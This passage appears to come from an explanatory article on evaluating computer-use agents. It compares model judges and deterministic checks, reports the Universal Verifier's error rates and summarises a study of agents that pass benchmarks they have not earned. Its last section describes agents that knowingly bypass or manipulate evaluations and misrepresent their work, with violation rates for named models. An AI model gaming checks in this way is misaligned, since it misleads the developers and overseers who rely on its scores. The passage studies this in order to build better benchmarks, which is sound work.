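If the Judge has a probability *q* of being right without the Probe, its expected reward for answering immediately is *q* − 0.7(1 − *q*), or 1.7*q* − 0.7. If the Probe always led to the right verdict, the reward for using it would be 0.7, which is higher than the expected reward for answering immediately whenever *q* is below about 82%. The real threshold is lower because the Probe doesn't always find the answer.

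The table compares the trained 4-billion-parameter Judge with GPT-5.4, which used the same Probe and received two examples. Each figure is the share of verdicts that matched the benchmark's deterministic evaluator.

| Benchmark | Trained Judge | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 82.00% | 81.40% |
| MobileWorld (phone apps) | 77.50% | 66.25% |
| WebArena-Verified Hard | 62.75% | 58.50% |

The trained system used 48–60% fewer Probe tokens than GPT-5.4, though that figure doesn't include running the Judge. On the web tasks it still disagreed with the evaluator 37% of the time, and training had improved the same small model by only 1.25 percentage points. Wang and colleagues treat the evaluator as correct, so the results don't show how many disagreements were the evaluator's mistakes.

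A Probe can also change the state it is inspecting. It is instructed not to edit or submit anything, but that is a weaker safeguard than limiting it to read-only commands. Even opening a menu may close a dialog that the verifier needs to check. Wang and colleagues record the deterministic result before the Probe starts, and anyone combining a Probe with deterministic checks should do the same.

### Microsoft's Universal Verifier

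*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes the Universal Verifier, which judges recordings of runs and doesn't inspect the live site. A model writes the scoring criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run, so that it can't fit them to what the agent did. The verifier then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. It scores the run with and without the screenshots to find claims that the screenshots contradict. A separate step checks for side effects.

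The system gives a process score, which measures how well the agent worked, and an outcome verdict, which records whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that did everything right until a login page blocked it can get a full process score and still fail on outcome.

| Test set | False-pass rate | False-rejection rate | *κ* with human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 runs labelled by Microsoft's experts | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |
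| 106 runs labelled by outside annotators | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

These are outcome results. The false-pass rates are low, but the verifier rejects almost a third of successful runs. Switching WebVoyager's older judge to GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses, produced the same trade-off. On Microsoft's runs, the judge's false-pass rate fell from 45% to 10%, but its false-rejection rate rose from 24% to 44%.

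The outside annotators' labels also need care, because the table uses the ones they gave after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons. Before that, their *κ* with the verifier was only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs they considered successful. The two annotators' *κ* with each other was 0.57. After seeing the verifier's reasons, they changed 34 outcome judgments, 33 of them to match its verdict. Some changes corrected real oversights, such as a cheaper Porsche that one annotator had missed although it was still visible in the search results. Others may have come from deferring to a detailed explanation.

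Human reviewers also apply different standards. A Microsoft expert reviewed 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' annotators had marked as successful and rejected eight of them.

A typical run with 47 screenshots needed 65 model calls, many of them in parallel. Repeating the evaluation with identical prompts gave *κ* values from 0.64 to 0.71, so a small improvement in one test could be due to chance.

### Choosing what the judge decides

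A model judge shouldn't be able to automatically overrule a deterministic check that can read the state the user asked for. Requiring both to pass is also risky, because it adds the judge's false rejections to the check's own.

A judge is more useful for evidence that a program can't interpret. *OpenComputer* left out of its benchmark 17 generated tasks with such requirements, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two boxes. Another option is to let a program check the file and a judge check the arrow, then report the two results separately.

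People can also use a judge to select runs for review by looking at where it disagrees with the check. This was an efficient way to find faulty checks in *OpenComputer*'s calibration, where about half of the tasks with disagreements exposed one. Reviewers should also look at a random sample of runs on which the graders agree, because shared mistakes never appear among the disagreements. When reviewers find a faulty check or task, they should repair it as well as correct the run's score.

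On live websites, a model judge may have to decide alone whether a run succeeded. Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents and worked with Microsoft on the Universal Verifier, used to compare runs with fixed reference paths on static sites. It switched to a model judge, partly because maintaining the paths took too much work. A judge also makes sense for open-ended answers, such as a summary of customers' complaints. Anyone using a judge needs to measure its error rates on similar tasks and have a way to send uncertain cases to a person.

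When a model judge gives the verdict, the same evidence may not always produce the same result. The provider may also change or withdraw the model, which makes an old score impossible to reproduce. Saving the screenshots, prompts, model version and reasons at least lets others examine the verdict. Sun and colleagues' system also saves its findings, so a developer can change the rules for combining them without repeating the inspection, though a new inspection may produce different findings.

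### Weak checks and deliberate exploitation

An agent can get a false pass without trying to deceive anyone. For example, an agent that misunderstands the task and stops at the address book passes the shop's URL check only because the check is weak. Another agent might know that it hasn't done the task and look for a way to satisfy the check anyway.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, make this distinction in a study of 3,810 passing runs, many of them on programming tasks. They call a pass "unearned" if it doesn't reflect the ability that the task is meant to test. An unearned pass counts as a "violation" only with evidence of three things:

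- **Mechanism:** the agent bypassed or manipulated the evaluation, or misrepresented its work.
- **Intent:** the agent knowingly chose to do so, unless the act was deceptive in itself.
- **Grade relevance:** the act affected the grade, or the agent meant it to.

Without all three, the pass is still unearned, but the study doesn't count it as deliberate exploitation. The developer has to repair the check either way, but evidence of intent also suggests that the agent may behave the same way on other tasks.

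Deciding on intent requires judgment, so a model judge labels each run and a second judge challenges the label. When two of the researchers labelled 39 runs, they agreed on 31 about whether the pass was legitimate, unearned or a violation. The automatic labels matched theirs on all 31, but this comparison leaves out the eight runs on which the researchers disagreed.

Violations didn't rise steadily as models improved. Luo and colleagues compared results on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks. Among the compared tasks that each model passed, they found violations on 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5, 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The models ran in different setups and passed different sets of tasks, so these figures don't measure a model's general tendency to exploit a check.

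A repair can block one recorded exploit but leave another way to do the same thing. Luo and colleagues therefore replay the recorded exploit, confirm that honest solutions still pass and have agents attempt the repaired task again. They review any new passes by the original standard. If no agent passes legitimately, they treat the exploit as closed but don't consider the task ready for use.
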